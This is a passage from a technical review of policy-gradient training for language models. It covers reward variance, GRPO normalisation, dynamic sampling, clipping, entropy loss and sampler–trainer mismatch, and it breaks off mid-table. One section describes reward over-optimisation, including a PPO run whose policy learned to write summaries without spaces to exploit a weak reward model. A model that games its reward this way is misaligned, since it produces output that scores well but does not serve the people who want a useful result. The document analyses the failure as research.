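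### Why an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly

A small gradient at the start of training would matter less if it grew quickly. In their 2025 sequel, Razin and colleagues prove that it can't, because low reward variance also makes the higher derivatives of the objective small. The time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by a fixed amount is at least on the order of

$$\big(\text{average reward variance over the training prompts}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

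If the variance is 1,000 times lower, this minimum time is ten times longer. The minimum applies to both the reward model's score and the true reward, but the proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps. If the policy has a separate logit for each response, the minimum is inversely proportional to the standard deviation, so the same drop in variance makes it about 32 times longer.

A reward model's accuracy doesn't depend on the gaps between its scores. A model that gives three responses 0.001, 0 and −0.001 orders them exactly as one that gives them 1, 0 and −1, but it produces a policy gradient 1,000 times smaller. A reward model can also score one good response far above the rest and order all the others wrongly. Razin and colleagues prove that such a model can raise the true reward much faster than a perfectly accurate one. Their upper bound on the time this takes is still inversely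 proportional to the good response's starting probability.

Therefore, no reward model is best for every policy. If a reward model separates only two responses, and a policy never gives either of them, its scores provide almost no gradient for that policy, though they could work well for another.

With a KL penalty, small reward gaps also move the optimum closer to the reference model. At β = 0.05 and a reward gap of 0.001, the optimal policy favours the better response only 2% more than the reference model does. A policy trained on such small gaps could reach its optimum exactly and still hardly improve.

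### Testing reward models as training signals

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia 2.8B, with a separate reward model, ArmoRM, standing in for true human preferences. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of on-policy and off-policy pairs. They made a sixth by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half of the training prompts, so the sixth model still ranked outputs perfectly but had lower reward variance. They put all the rewards on a common scale before training the policy.

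| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on-policy | Accuracy off-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

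They then trained the policy against each reward in three runs of six epochs. They used RLOO, a policy-gradient method in which the baseline for each response is the average reward of the others in its group. The perfectly accurate, low-variance reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. For about the first two epochs, one of the trained reward models even raised the true reward faster than ArmoRM did. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the trained reward models and sometimes fell, which is over-optimisation.

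Slow optimisation may not be the only reason for the shortfall under the low-variance reward, because these runs used a KL penalty (β = 0.05). On the half of the prompts whose scores were shrunk, the penalty keeps the optimum close to the reference model, so even perfect training would gain little there. Razin and colleagues found that changing β made no noticeable difference to the trends, but that doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from the optimum rather than from slow optimisation.

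After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the rise in the true reward. Accuracy alone correlated negatively with the true reward, partly because the experiment included an artificial reward with perfect accuracy and very low variance. Repeating the experiment with different settings gave weaker results for the true reward.

| Experiment | Correlation with variance | Correlation with the average of variance and accuracy |
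|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Pythia 1B, different supervised data | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Pythia 1B, different stand-in for true preferences | 0.39 | 0.73 |

These correlations are imprecise because each experiment used only six reward models. In the third experiment, the five trained reward models also had similar variances, which made any correlation hard to detect. Variance seems to predict how fast the policy raises the score it is training on, but progress on the true reward also requires accuracy.

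A second set of experiments used four public reward models of up to 8 billion parameters and policies of up to about 3 billion. The table gives the rise in the true reward after two epochs of RLOO.

| Policy | GRM Gemma 2B | GRM Llama 3B | Tulu 2 8B | RM-Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.140 | 0.167 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, supervised | 0.280 | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
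| Llama 3.2 3B, supervised | 0.248 | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.096 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The best reward model depends on the policy, as the theory predicts, though several of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. RM-Gemma 2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in the score it assigned. But it was the least accurate on the policies' own responses and was never the best by the true reward. The Instruct models had the lowest reward variance and gained least, which fits the theory, although they may also have had less to learn.

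The algorithm matters too. When Razin and colleagues replaced RLOO with GRPO, the 8-billion-parameter reward model no longer had an advantage on the supervised Llama 3.2 1B, because all four reward models gave rises between 0.274 and 0.290.

### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation looks like a direct remedy for low variance. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out its effect when each response is simply right or wrong. If k of the G responses in a group are right, the standard deviation is

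$$s = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

The update is proportional to the average log-probability gradient of the right responses minus that of the wrong ones. GRPO divides each reward's deviation from the group mean by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, s, and the difference is then multiplied by s. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits this division, multiplies it by s². With one success in a group of eight, the multipliers are 0.33 and 0.11, so the division triples the update. If all eight responses fail, both multipliers are zero and there is no update.

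The next table averages over random groups of eight, in a simplified case where each prompt has one trainable logit.

| Success probability | Groups with equal rewards | Average update without division | Average update with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.219 | 0.464 |
| 5% | 66% | 0.042 | 0.117 |
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 0.0009 | 0.0026 |

When a prompt's success probability is 0.1%, the division raises its weight only from 0.4% to 0.6% of the weight of a prompt with a 50% success probability. The division can't raise it further because nearly all of the harder prompt's groups contain no success.

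The division has a stronger effect in larger groups. In the limit of very large groups, it changes the objective for each prompt from the success probability p to $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, which puts more weight on very hard and very easy prompts. Bay and Yearick estimate that on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, this would raise those prompts' share of the gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%. Getting 95% of the large-group update takes 11 responses for a prompt that the policy solves half the time, but 69 for one it solves 5% of the time. In their simulation of 6,000 prompts with one parameter each, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled, but they have not shown the same difference in a language model.

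The effect is different with a learned reward, whose scores are almost never exactly equal. If two responses score 0.501 and 0.499, dividing by the standard deviation turns their advantages into 1 and −1, the same as for scores of 0.9 and 0.1. Unlike Adam, this division therefore enlarges the update from each low-variance prompt separately. But a gap of 0.002 may just be the reward model's error, in which case the policy gets a strong push in a random direction. Razin and colleagues similarly warn that multiplying all rewards by a constant amplifies noise in the estimated gradient, though in their preliminary tests this scaling didn't change the trends.

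### Discarding uninformative prompts

Groups with equal rewards are common even in ordinary training data. On Big-Math, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight responses would be all correct or all incorrect, and subsampling the recorded responses gave a figure within two percentage points. The share can also grow during training. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the number of prompts with only correct answers kept increasing, which left fewer useful prompts in each batch.

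DAPO's remedy is *dynamic sampling*, which discards every group whose answers are all right or all wrong and samples more prompts until the batch is full. DAPO tested this while training Qwen 2.5 32B on mathematics, with 16 responses per prompt. Plain GRPO scored 30% on AIME 2024, a competition-mathematics test. Four other changes raised the score to 42%, and adding dynamic sampling raised it to 50%.

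The gain of eight percentage points is large, but AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so it equals between two and three more problems solved. Dynamic sampling was also the last of five additions, and its effect might differ without the other four.

Discarded groups had no reward gradient, so the benefit must come from the groups that replace them. Having more groups with unequal rewards in each step makes the gradient estimate less noisy, much as a larger batch would. But if 44% of groups have equal rewards, filling a batch requires sampling about 1.8 times as many groups. Yu and colleagues report that total training time didn't rise much, because the model needed fewer steps and because the longest responses determined how long sampling took.

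*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that dynamic sampling discards most hard prompts and biases training towards those of medium difficulty. It does discard most hard prompts, but plain GRPO has the same bias because it also gets no gradient from a group in which every response fails. When a hard prompt does produce a success, dynamic sampling keeps the group, which counts as much as it would have without filtering, so the filter doesn't create or remove the bias.

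*Reinforce-Ada* instead takes more samples for harder prompts. This addresses the problem, but the number needed rises quickly as prompts get harder. For an even chance of at least one success, a policy needs 14 samples at a success probability of 5% and 693 at 0.1%.

Newer methods try to avoid wasting samples on uninformative prompts. *LEEPS* (2026) selects prompts that are likely to give mixed results before sampling any responses, while still exploring prompts whose usefulness is uncertain. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes related work in which the share of groups without a gradient differed greatly between tasks. Filtering a training set that mixes tasks could therefore shift training towards some of them, unless the developer controls the proportions.

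### Learning from groups that all fail

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proposes increasing the advantage of rare correct answers within dynamic sampling. This makes better use of the successes the policy finds, but it doesn't help with prompts whose samples all fail.

When every sampled answer in a group is wrong, *EmoGavel* (2026), which trains a model to judge preferences about emotional content, adds the correct answer to the group. The model then gets a gradient towards an answer it didn't sample, as in supervised training. This is easy when the task is to choose between two options and the correct one is known, but for open-ended writing someone would first have to supply a good response.

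According to *EP-GRPO*, another method, RL-ZVP, uses the policy's uncertainty about each token to create nonzero advantages for groups whose answers all get the same reward. This changes the weights, but uncertainty doesn't show which answer is better, so the update may not raise the reward.

*What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends recording the share of equal-reward groups from the first step and suggests replacing right-or-wrong rewards with graded ones. Graded rewards help if they distinguish a partly correct answer from a useless one, but they can also reduce the share of equal-reward groups to zero when the scores differ only by noise. With a learned reward, developers should therefore record the reward's standard deviation on each prompt and compare it with the reward model's typical error.

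## Why does policy-gradient training become unstable?

A policy gradient trains on the current policy's own responses, so a bad step also worsens the data for the next one. Suppose the policy is equally likely to give two responses, with rewards of 1 and 0, and a noisy step lowers the better one's logit by 4 relative to the other. The better response's probability falls to 1.8%, and the gradient of the average reward falls from 0.25 to 0.018. A group of eight samples now contains the better response only 14% of the time. In offline DPO, by contrast, a bad step doesn't change the training pairs, and the pairs it pushed the wrong way get a stronger gradient next time.

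Most bad updates do no lasting harm, because the policy still produces enough good responses for later batches to correct the error. Training becomes unstable when errors accumulate faster than new samples can correct them, or when the policy's responses become so alike that the samples contain nothing better to learn from.

### Noise in the gradient

A policy gradient is an average over all the responses the policy could give, but training estimates it from only a few, so the estimate is noisy. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) explains that subtracting a baseline from the reward can greatly reduce this noise without changing the average gradient.

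For example, suppose two equally likely responses have rewards of 11 and 10. The true gradient with respect to the gap between their logits is 0.25. Without a baseline, each sample of the better response gives an estimate of 11 × 0.5 = 5.5, and each sample of the worse one gives 10 × (−0.5) = −5. The standard deviation of a single estimate is 21 times the gradient, so it takes 441 samples to reduce the standard error to the size of the gradient. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 from the rewards makes the estimate exactly 0.25 for both responses.

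A response has hundreds or thousands of tokens but usually only one reward, and GRPO gives every token in the response the same advantage. A sensible opening sentence in a wrong answer therefore becomes less likely along with the mistake. Over many samples, correct answers that open the same way cancel this effect, but a small batch may not contain any.

### Errors of the value model

PPO usually trains a *value model* alongside the policy. This network reads an unfinished response and predicts the reward that the finished one will get. If the prediction rises after a token, the token probably helped. With $V(s_t)$ for the prediction before token $t$ and $r_t$ for any reward given at that token, the surprise at each token is

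$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

and the token's advantage is a weighted sum of this surprise and all later ones:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The general formula also has a discount factor, which is 1 here. At λ = 0, the advantage depends on the change in the value model's prediction across a single token, so it has little noise, but any error in the value model directly affects the policy's update. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the actual reward minus $V(s_t)$, which is noisier but doesn't depend on later predictions.

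λ is commonly set to 0.95. The final temporal-difference error then has a weight of 7.7% for a token 50 places before the end of a response. At 500 places, the weight is 7 × 10⁻¹², so the value model alone determines the advantage of the early tokens in a long answer. VAPO, a 2025 version of PPO for long reasoning, pretrains the value model and adapts λ to the response length. GRPO and RLOO avoid the problem because they don't use a value model.

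The value model's initial predictions can also be badly wrong. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts and, like OpenAI, initialised the value model as a copy of the reward model. A reward model learns to score only the last token, and its output at earlier tokens was almost always negative. In one summary it rose from −4.87 at the first token to 0.65 at the last. The value model therefore had to unlearn these scores while the policy was already training on its predictions. Huang and colleagues still recommend this initialisation because earlier work had found that it improves the first gradients and reduces drift.

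### Importance ratios and clipping

After the first step on a batch, the samples no longer come from the current policy. PPO and GRPO correct for this with an importance ratio for each token:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that produced the sample. If a token had a probability of 20% at sampling time and now has 25%, its ratio is 1.25. The current policy would produce it 1.25 times as often as it appears in the batch, so it gets 1.25 times the weight.

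PPO maximises the smaller of two quantities, one with the ratio as it is and one with the ratio held between 1 − ε and 1 + ε:

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big).$$

At the usual ε of 0.2, this has the following effect on a token's probability:

| Ratio | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Pushes it up | No gradient |
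| 0.8 to 1.2 | Pushes it up | Pushes it down |
| Above 1.2 | No gradient | Pushes it down, with a weight equal to the ratio |

Clipping stops the loss from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved far enough in the intended direction. It doesn't pull the probability back, and updates for other tokens can move it further because they change the same parameters. Clipping also sets no upper limit on the weight of a token that has a negative advantage and has become more likely since sampling. If such a token has become ten times as likely, it gets ten times the usual weight and can dominate a small batch.

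The limits also favour tokens that are already likely. A token with a probability of 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the upper limit, a ratio of 1.2, while a token at 1% loses its gradient at 1.2%. DAPO raised the upper limit to 1.28 for this reason.

This limit matters more than most settings. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training recipes, mostly for an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with automatic checkers. With DAPO's loss, increasing the upper limit first raised and then lowered the pass rate that training was approaching. The CISPO loss, which keeps every token's gradient and caps only the ratio that multiplies it, was much less sensitive. Caps of 4, 5 and 8 gave about the same results.

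Ratios are also easy to miscalculate in software. *Dropout* switches off random parts of the network during training, so the same weights give a different probability each time. Huang and colleagues disabled it because the ratios would otherwise differ from 1 before the policy had changed. Numerical differences between the sampling and training software have a similar effect.

### Why long answers are harder

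The exact correction for a whole response is the product of its token probability ratios. Even when each ratio is too close to 1 to be clipped, the product over many tokens can be very far from 1.

| Tokens in the response | Every ratio 1.01 | Every ratio 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.6 | 0.61 |
| 500 | 145 | 0.0066 |
| 5,000 | 4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10⁻²² |

At 500 tokens, the response in the middle column would count 22,000 times as much as the one on its right, so a batch weighted this way would in effect contain only a few responses. PPO and GRPO avoid this by giving each token only its own ratio. This introduces a bias, because the exact correction for a token also includes the ratios of all the tokens before it. Without those earlier ratios, the update doesn't account for whether the current policy would still write the text before the token.

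Length also causes a more practical problem, because the software cuts off responses that exceed a cap set by developers. In Khatri and colleagues' runs with 768 responses per update, training usually broke down when 10–15% of responses were cut off, and performance did not recover without intervention. They attribute this partly to the smaller number of usable responses in each batch. In their most stable recipe, the share of responses cut off stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training.

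### One ratio per response

GSPO (group sequence policy optimization), a variant of GRPO from 2025, uses one ratio for the whole response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives two reasons for this: token ratios are often numerically unstable, and the correction should apply to the same unit as the reward, which is the response. To keep long responses from producing enormous ratios, GSPO takes the geometric mean of the token ratios:

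$$s = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t\Big)^{1/T}.$$

If all 500 tokens in a response have a ratio of 1.01, their product is 145, but $s$, their geometric mean, is only 1.01. GSPO clips $s$ and multiplies every token's gradient by it. *HISPO* (2026) shows this in a side-by-side derivation with GRPO.

A weight of 1.01 barely corrects for a response that has become 145 times as likely. GSPO's benefit therefore probably comes from clipping whole responses. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested this by training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics using GSPO's clipping, with and without the weights. The two learning curves mostly overlapped.

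The clipping range must be much narrower for sequence ratios than for token ratios. Khatri and colleagues found that the scale recommended in the GSPO paper, around 0.0001, worked poorly for their model, while 0.004 and 0.005 both worked well. Even a limit of 1.004 allows the probability of a 500-token response to grow sevenfold between samplings. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that such tight limits can slow learning and that a shared ratio hides which tokens deserve credit. The second objection is weaker than it sounds, because GRPO also gives every token in a response the same advantage.

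When Khatri and colleagues changed only the loss in an early version of their recipe, GSPO and CISPO both reached a much higher pass rate than DAPO's loss. But several GSPO runs diverged partway through, with sudden drops in performance. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint fixed the 8-billion-parameter runs but not those of the larger Llama 4 Scout, and a search found no bugs. GSPO is still used for long tasks. *ACLArena* (2026) chose it for every stage of training agents, on the grounds that token ratios are too noisy over long outputs.

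### How old can the samples be?

Sampling is slow, so developers want to make as many updates as possible on each batch of responses. GRPO usually makes about 4 updates per round of sampling, a number called μ. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) raised μ to 1,024, so that a run of 4,096 updates needed only four rounds of sampling. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

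| Model | GRPO, μ = 4 | GRPO, μ = 1,024 | μ-GRPO, μ = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 22.6% | 18.3% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, base | 29.5% | 25.5% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, base | 50.3% | 41.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | 47.3% | 41.8% | 48.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 66.1% | 60.2% | 68.6% |

Ordinary GRPO lost between 4 and 9 points with samples 256 times as old, but it didn't collapse, because clipping removed more and more tokens from the update as the policy moved away from the samples. When Tian and colleagues widened the clipping limits to between 0 and 5 on Qwen 2.5 Math 7B, the model learned quickly at first and then collapsed. The old samples evidently contained both useful information and something harmful that tight clipping had kept out.

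Tian and colleagues traced the instability to responses with a negative advantage. Because the samples stay fixed for 1,024 updates, training can keep lowering the probability of the same wrong answers until some of their tokens have almost none left. The researchers measured this with the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when sampled. In these responses, the average ratio dropped sharply in runs that collapsed and stayed near 1 in stable runs. They then identified tokens whose ratio had fallen below a threshold such as 0.0001 and tried removing different parts of the responses from the update. Training still collapsed when they removed only the low-ratio tokens, but not when they removed the other tokens that came after the first low-ratio one.

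Training becomes unstable because GRPO weights each token by its own probability ratio and leaves out the product of earlier tokens' ratios. Suppose a token in a wrong answer had a probability of 30% at sampling time and now has 0.002%. Its ratio is about 0.00007, so its own gradient is negligible. The current policy almost never generates the text that follows, and an exact correction would divide the weight of every later token by 15,000. But those tokens' own ratios are still around 1, so GRPO keeps lowering their probabilities at nearly full strength. These updates serve no purpose, and they change parameters that the policy also uses for text it does generate.

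μ-GRPO keeps the wide limits and drops the whole response if it has a negative advantage and any token below the threshold. GSPO's clipping would often do the same. One ratio of 0.0001 among 500 tokens, with the rest at 1, gives a geometric mean of 0.982, which is already outside a limit of 0.996.

μ-GRPO cut training time by a factor of 1.53 on average and matched or beat standard GRPO on four of the five models, though three of these four gains were below one point. Tian and colleagues also reported each run's best checkpoint, chosen by the same benchmarks, which favours methods that do well early and hides any later decline. In a test on programming problems, also with automatic checks, μ-GRPO scored 38.6% and GRPO 39.3%, with less than half the training time for μ-GRPO.

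### Loss of entropy

*Entropy* measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. For probabilities $p_i$, it is $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. Two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a 99:1 split has 0.056. If entropy falls to nearly zero, the policy gives almost the same response every time, so the rewards in a group become equal and the gradient vanishes.

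Entropy fell sharply early in training in run after run when Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained models without measures to preserve it. A summary on Leon Ericsson's blog (2025) gives the figures for their eleven open models. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual improvement. Cui and colleagues fitted the relation between entropy H and benchmark performance R with

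$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where a and b are constants. When the entropy is used up, performance can rise no further than b − a.

Entropy falls because the tokens that earn a high reward are usually ones the policy already favours. For example, a policy that chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20% has an entropy of 0.50. Raising the likelier token's logit by 1 lowers the entropy to 0.29, while raising the rarer token's logit by 1 increases it to 0.67. Cui and colleagues show that the change in entropy depends on the covariance between a token's probability and the change in its logit. This covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, so entropy kept falling.

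A policy can have low entropy and still be following the loss. These runs had no KL penalty, and without one, a policy that always gives the same correct answer is optimal. However, the policy may settle on one kind of answer before it finds better ones. With a KL penalty, the optimum keeps some of the reference model's variety, so a policy that loses that variety has moved away from the optimum.

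To slow the decline, Cui and colleagues restrict the updates of the tokens with the highest covariance. One method, Clip-Cov, removes the gradient of some of them, and the other, KL-Cov, applies a KL penalty to them. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the training library they used, gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|
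| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

When GRPO's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times as high. KL-Cov's 6.4-point lead on the larger model is substantial, but part of it comes from small competition tests, where a few problems can change the score a lot.

But higher entropy doesn't guarantee a better model. Khatri and colleagues compared runs with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048 and found that entropy fell almost identically at each step, yet the run with the larger batch did much better on benchmarks throughout. A single formula linking entropy to performance can't describe both runs, so the constants a and b must depend on the training recipe as well as the model. Entropy may still help detect other problems. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large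 Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models that lost more entropy were also worse calibrated, meaning their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right.

### Batch size, optimiser settings and random seeds

Khatri and colleagues measured the effect of batch size by fitting an S-shaped curve to each run's pass rate on held-out problems. The curve gives the pass rate at which the run would level off and the compute needed to reach half of the total gain.

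| Batch size | GPU-hours to half the gain | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2,818 | 60.5% |
| 768 | 2,542 | 61.0% |
| 2,048 | 10,909 | 64.5% |

The largest batch needed about four times as much compute to reach the halfway point, so a short comparison would have favoured the smaller ones. Three runs of the same recipe with a batch size of 768 had final pass rates within 1.5 points of their average, and Khatri and colleagues treat differences of less than 2 points as noise. By that standard, 512 and 768 are equally good and 2,048 is better. Sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the number of responses, so going from 768 to 2,048 reduces it by about 40%. The split between prompts and responses per prompt mattered less. With 8 to 32 responses per prompt and the same total, final pass rates ranged from 58.5% to 61.0%.

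The same team showed that long policy-gradient runs can be stable. A run with their combined recipe, ScaleRL, lasted 7,400 steps and used 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second. Replacing CISPO with DAPO's loss in this recipe hardly changed the final pass rate, although the choice of loss had made a large difference in the weaker early recipe. An unstable setting may therefore do little harm in an otherwise sound recipe, so results from changing one setting at a time are hard to apply to other recipes.

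Too high a learning rate can ruin a run, as Razin and colleagues' PPO experiments on NarrativeQA showed. ScaleRL used a constant rate of 0.0000005 after a short warm-up, with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Huang and colleagues used AdamW at 0.000003, six times as high, for models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. Neither team reports comparing learning rates, so the difference doesn't show which rate is safer.

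The two recipes differ much more in Adam's constant ε, which was 10⁻⁵ for Huang and colleagues and 10⁻¹⁵ for ScaleRL. As in DPO training, the larger value shortens the steps when gradients are weak. The smaller value keeps the steps at full size, which speeds up learning from weak gradients but does the same to steps where the gradient is mostly noise.

### Instability with a learned reward

Almost all the recent evidence comes from training on mathematics problems with automatic checkers, whereas preference training uses a learned reward. Importance ratios are calculated the same way in both cases, so old samples and long responses should cause similar problems, though the size of the problems may differ. For example, the summaries that Huang et al. trained on had at most 53 tokens, and a ratio of 1.01 per token multiplies to only 1.7 over that length. Khatri et al., Tian et al. and Cui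 et al. also trained without a KL penalty. Preference training usually has one, which should slow both the drift away from old samples and the loss of entropy, but we can't tell from their experiments by how much.

Training can also over-optimise a learned reward, and whether this happens can depend on the random seed. Huang and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes with PPO, using four random seeds for each size. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones almost 80% of the time. At 1 billion parameters, two runs ended with KL divergences of about 50 and 85 and won less than 20% of comparisons. One of these models had learned to write summaries with no spaces between the words.

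The optimiser did what it was meant to do in these two runs, since their reward after subtracting the KL penalty was higher than in the other runs. At β = 0.05, a KL divergence of 85 subtracts 4.25 points from the reward, but the reward model scored the run-together text highly enough to more than offset this. The reward model was probably the main weakness, since the 1-billion-parameter version agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, compared with 73% and 77% for the two larger versions. The random seed then determined whether the policy found the text that exploited it.

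The way the reward enters the update also matters. A reward model's score is meaningful only at the end-of-text token, so Huang and colleagues gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary that didn't end with one. Dividing the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation made the summaries shorter and lowered the win rate, but the difference in win rate largely disappeared among summaries of similar length.

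Zheng and colleagues, who also worked with learned rewards, describe PPO as sensitive to its settings and prone to repeated failure. They recommend monitoring the KL divergence from the supervised model, the length of responses and the policy's *perplexity* (the exponential of its average loss per token), because these indicate stability better than the reward or the loss does. In Huang and colleagues' two failed runs, monitoring the KL divergence would have revealed the problem while the reward was still rising.

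## Does a mismatch between the sampling and training software cause collapse?

Importance ratios correct for samples that an older version of the policy produced. If the sampler has the newest weights, every ratio should equal 1 at the first update. Often some don't, because developers usually sample responses with a program that generates text quickly, such as vLLM, and calculate gradients with one that splits the work across many GPUs, such as FSDP. Even with the same weights, the two programs calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text, which researchers call *training-inference mismatch*. Most of the differences are tiny, but since 2025 several teams have blamed them for collapses.

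### Why the same weights give different probabilities

Computers round the numbers they store, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Most language-model training uses BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is 1.0078. If a program starts with 1 and adds 0.003 twice, rounding after each addition, both results round down to 1. If it adds the two small numbers together first, the total is 1.006, which rounds up to 1.0078.

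The sampler generates one token at a time, while the trainer processes all the tokens of a finished response in parallel. They also use different *kernels* (the small GPU programs that carry out each operation), which split long sums into different pieces. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) points out that even a single kernel may split its sums differently when the batch size changes. Some samplers also use FP8, an 8-bit format that is faster but rounds more coarsely.

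The same paper traces one sentence that Qwen3 8B wrote, beginning "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The sampler and the trainer agreed closely on most tokens, but after "states" the sampler's most likely token was "that", while the trainer gave a 56% probability to a colon and a line break.

Unlikely tokens are the most vulnerable to this mismatch. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if rounding changes each logit by at most ε, the log-probability of a token with probability p changes by at most about 2ε(1 − p). At ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.0002 for a token with 99% probability and 0.02 for one with 0.1%. The sampler is also more likely to pick a rare token when rounding has raised its probability, so it tends to give the rare tokens it picks a higher probability than the trainer does.

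The assumption that the maximum error is small is doubtful for *mixture-of-experts* models, which activate only a few of their many sub-networks for each token. A tiny rounding difference can change which sub-networks the model activates, which changes every later calculation. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that extreme disagreements were much more common in such a model than in an ordinary one, especially where the two programs had chosen different sub-networks at many layers.

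### How the mismatch biases the gradient

Let π be the trainer's distribution over responses and μ the sampler's. The policy gradient should average $R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y)$ over responses from π, where R is the reward, but the responses come from μ. Rewriting the average over μ as a weighted average over π gives the error:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\left(\frac{\mu(y)}{\pi(y)} - 1\right) R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y)\right].$$

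A response that the sampler produces 10% too often gets 10% too much weight.

The bias can move the weights even when there is nothing to learn. Suppose the trainer gives two tokens 50% each, the sampler gives them 60% and 40%, and both have an advantage of 1. The gradients of their log-probabilities with respect to the gap between their logits are 0.5 and −0.5. The average gradient would be zero under the trainer's probabilities, but under the sampler's it is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, which pulls the trainer's policy towards the sampler's. If both tokens have an advantage of −1, the update pushes the trainer's policy away from the sampler's.

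*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) follows earlier work in calling this part of the gradient the *drift*. Subtracting a group's average reward doesn't remove the drift, because advantages that average zero over a prompt's responses may not average zero at each point in a response. After a mistake, for example, most continuations lead to a wrong answer, so their advantages usually average below zero. Copying the new weights to the sampler doesn't remove the drift either, because rounding brings the mismatch back.

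The error can be larger in longer responses. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Precision* that the bias is at most proportional to the square of the response length, so tripling the length raises this limit ninefold.

In principle, multiplying each response's gradient by π(y)/μ(y) removes the bias. But like the ratios for old samples, this ratio can be very large for a long response, so researchers either cap it (*truncation*) or discard the tokens or responses whose ratio is too large (*masking*). Many methods apply the ratio to each token separately, which leaves some bias, as it does in PPO and GRPO.

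### The case against BF16

The first rival explanation is the number format. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes going back to FP16, an older format that also has 16 bits but uses more of them for precision.

| | BF16 | FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| Bits for range | 8 | 5 |
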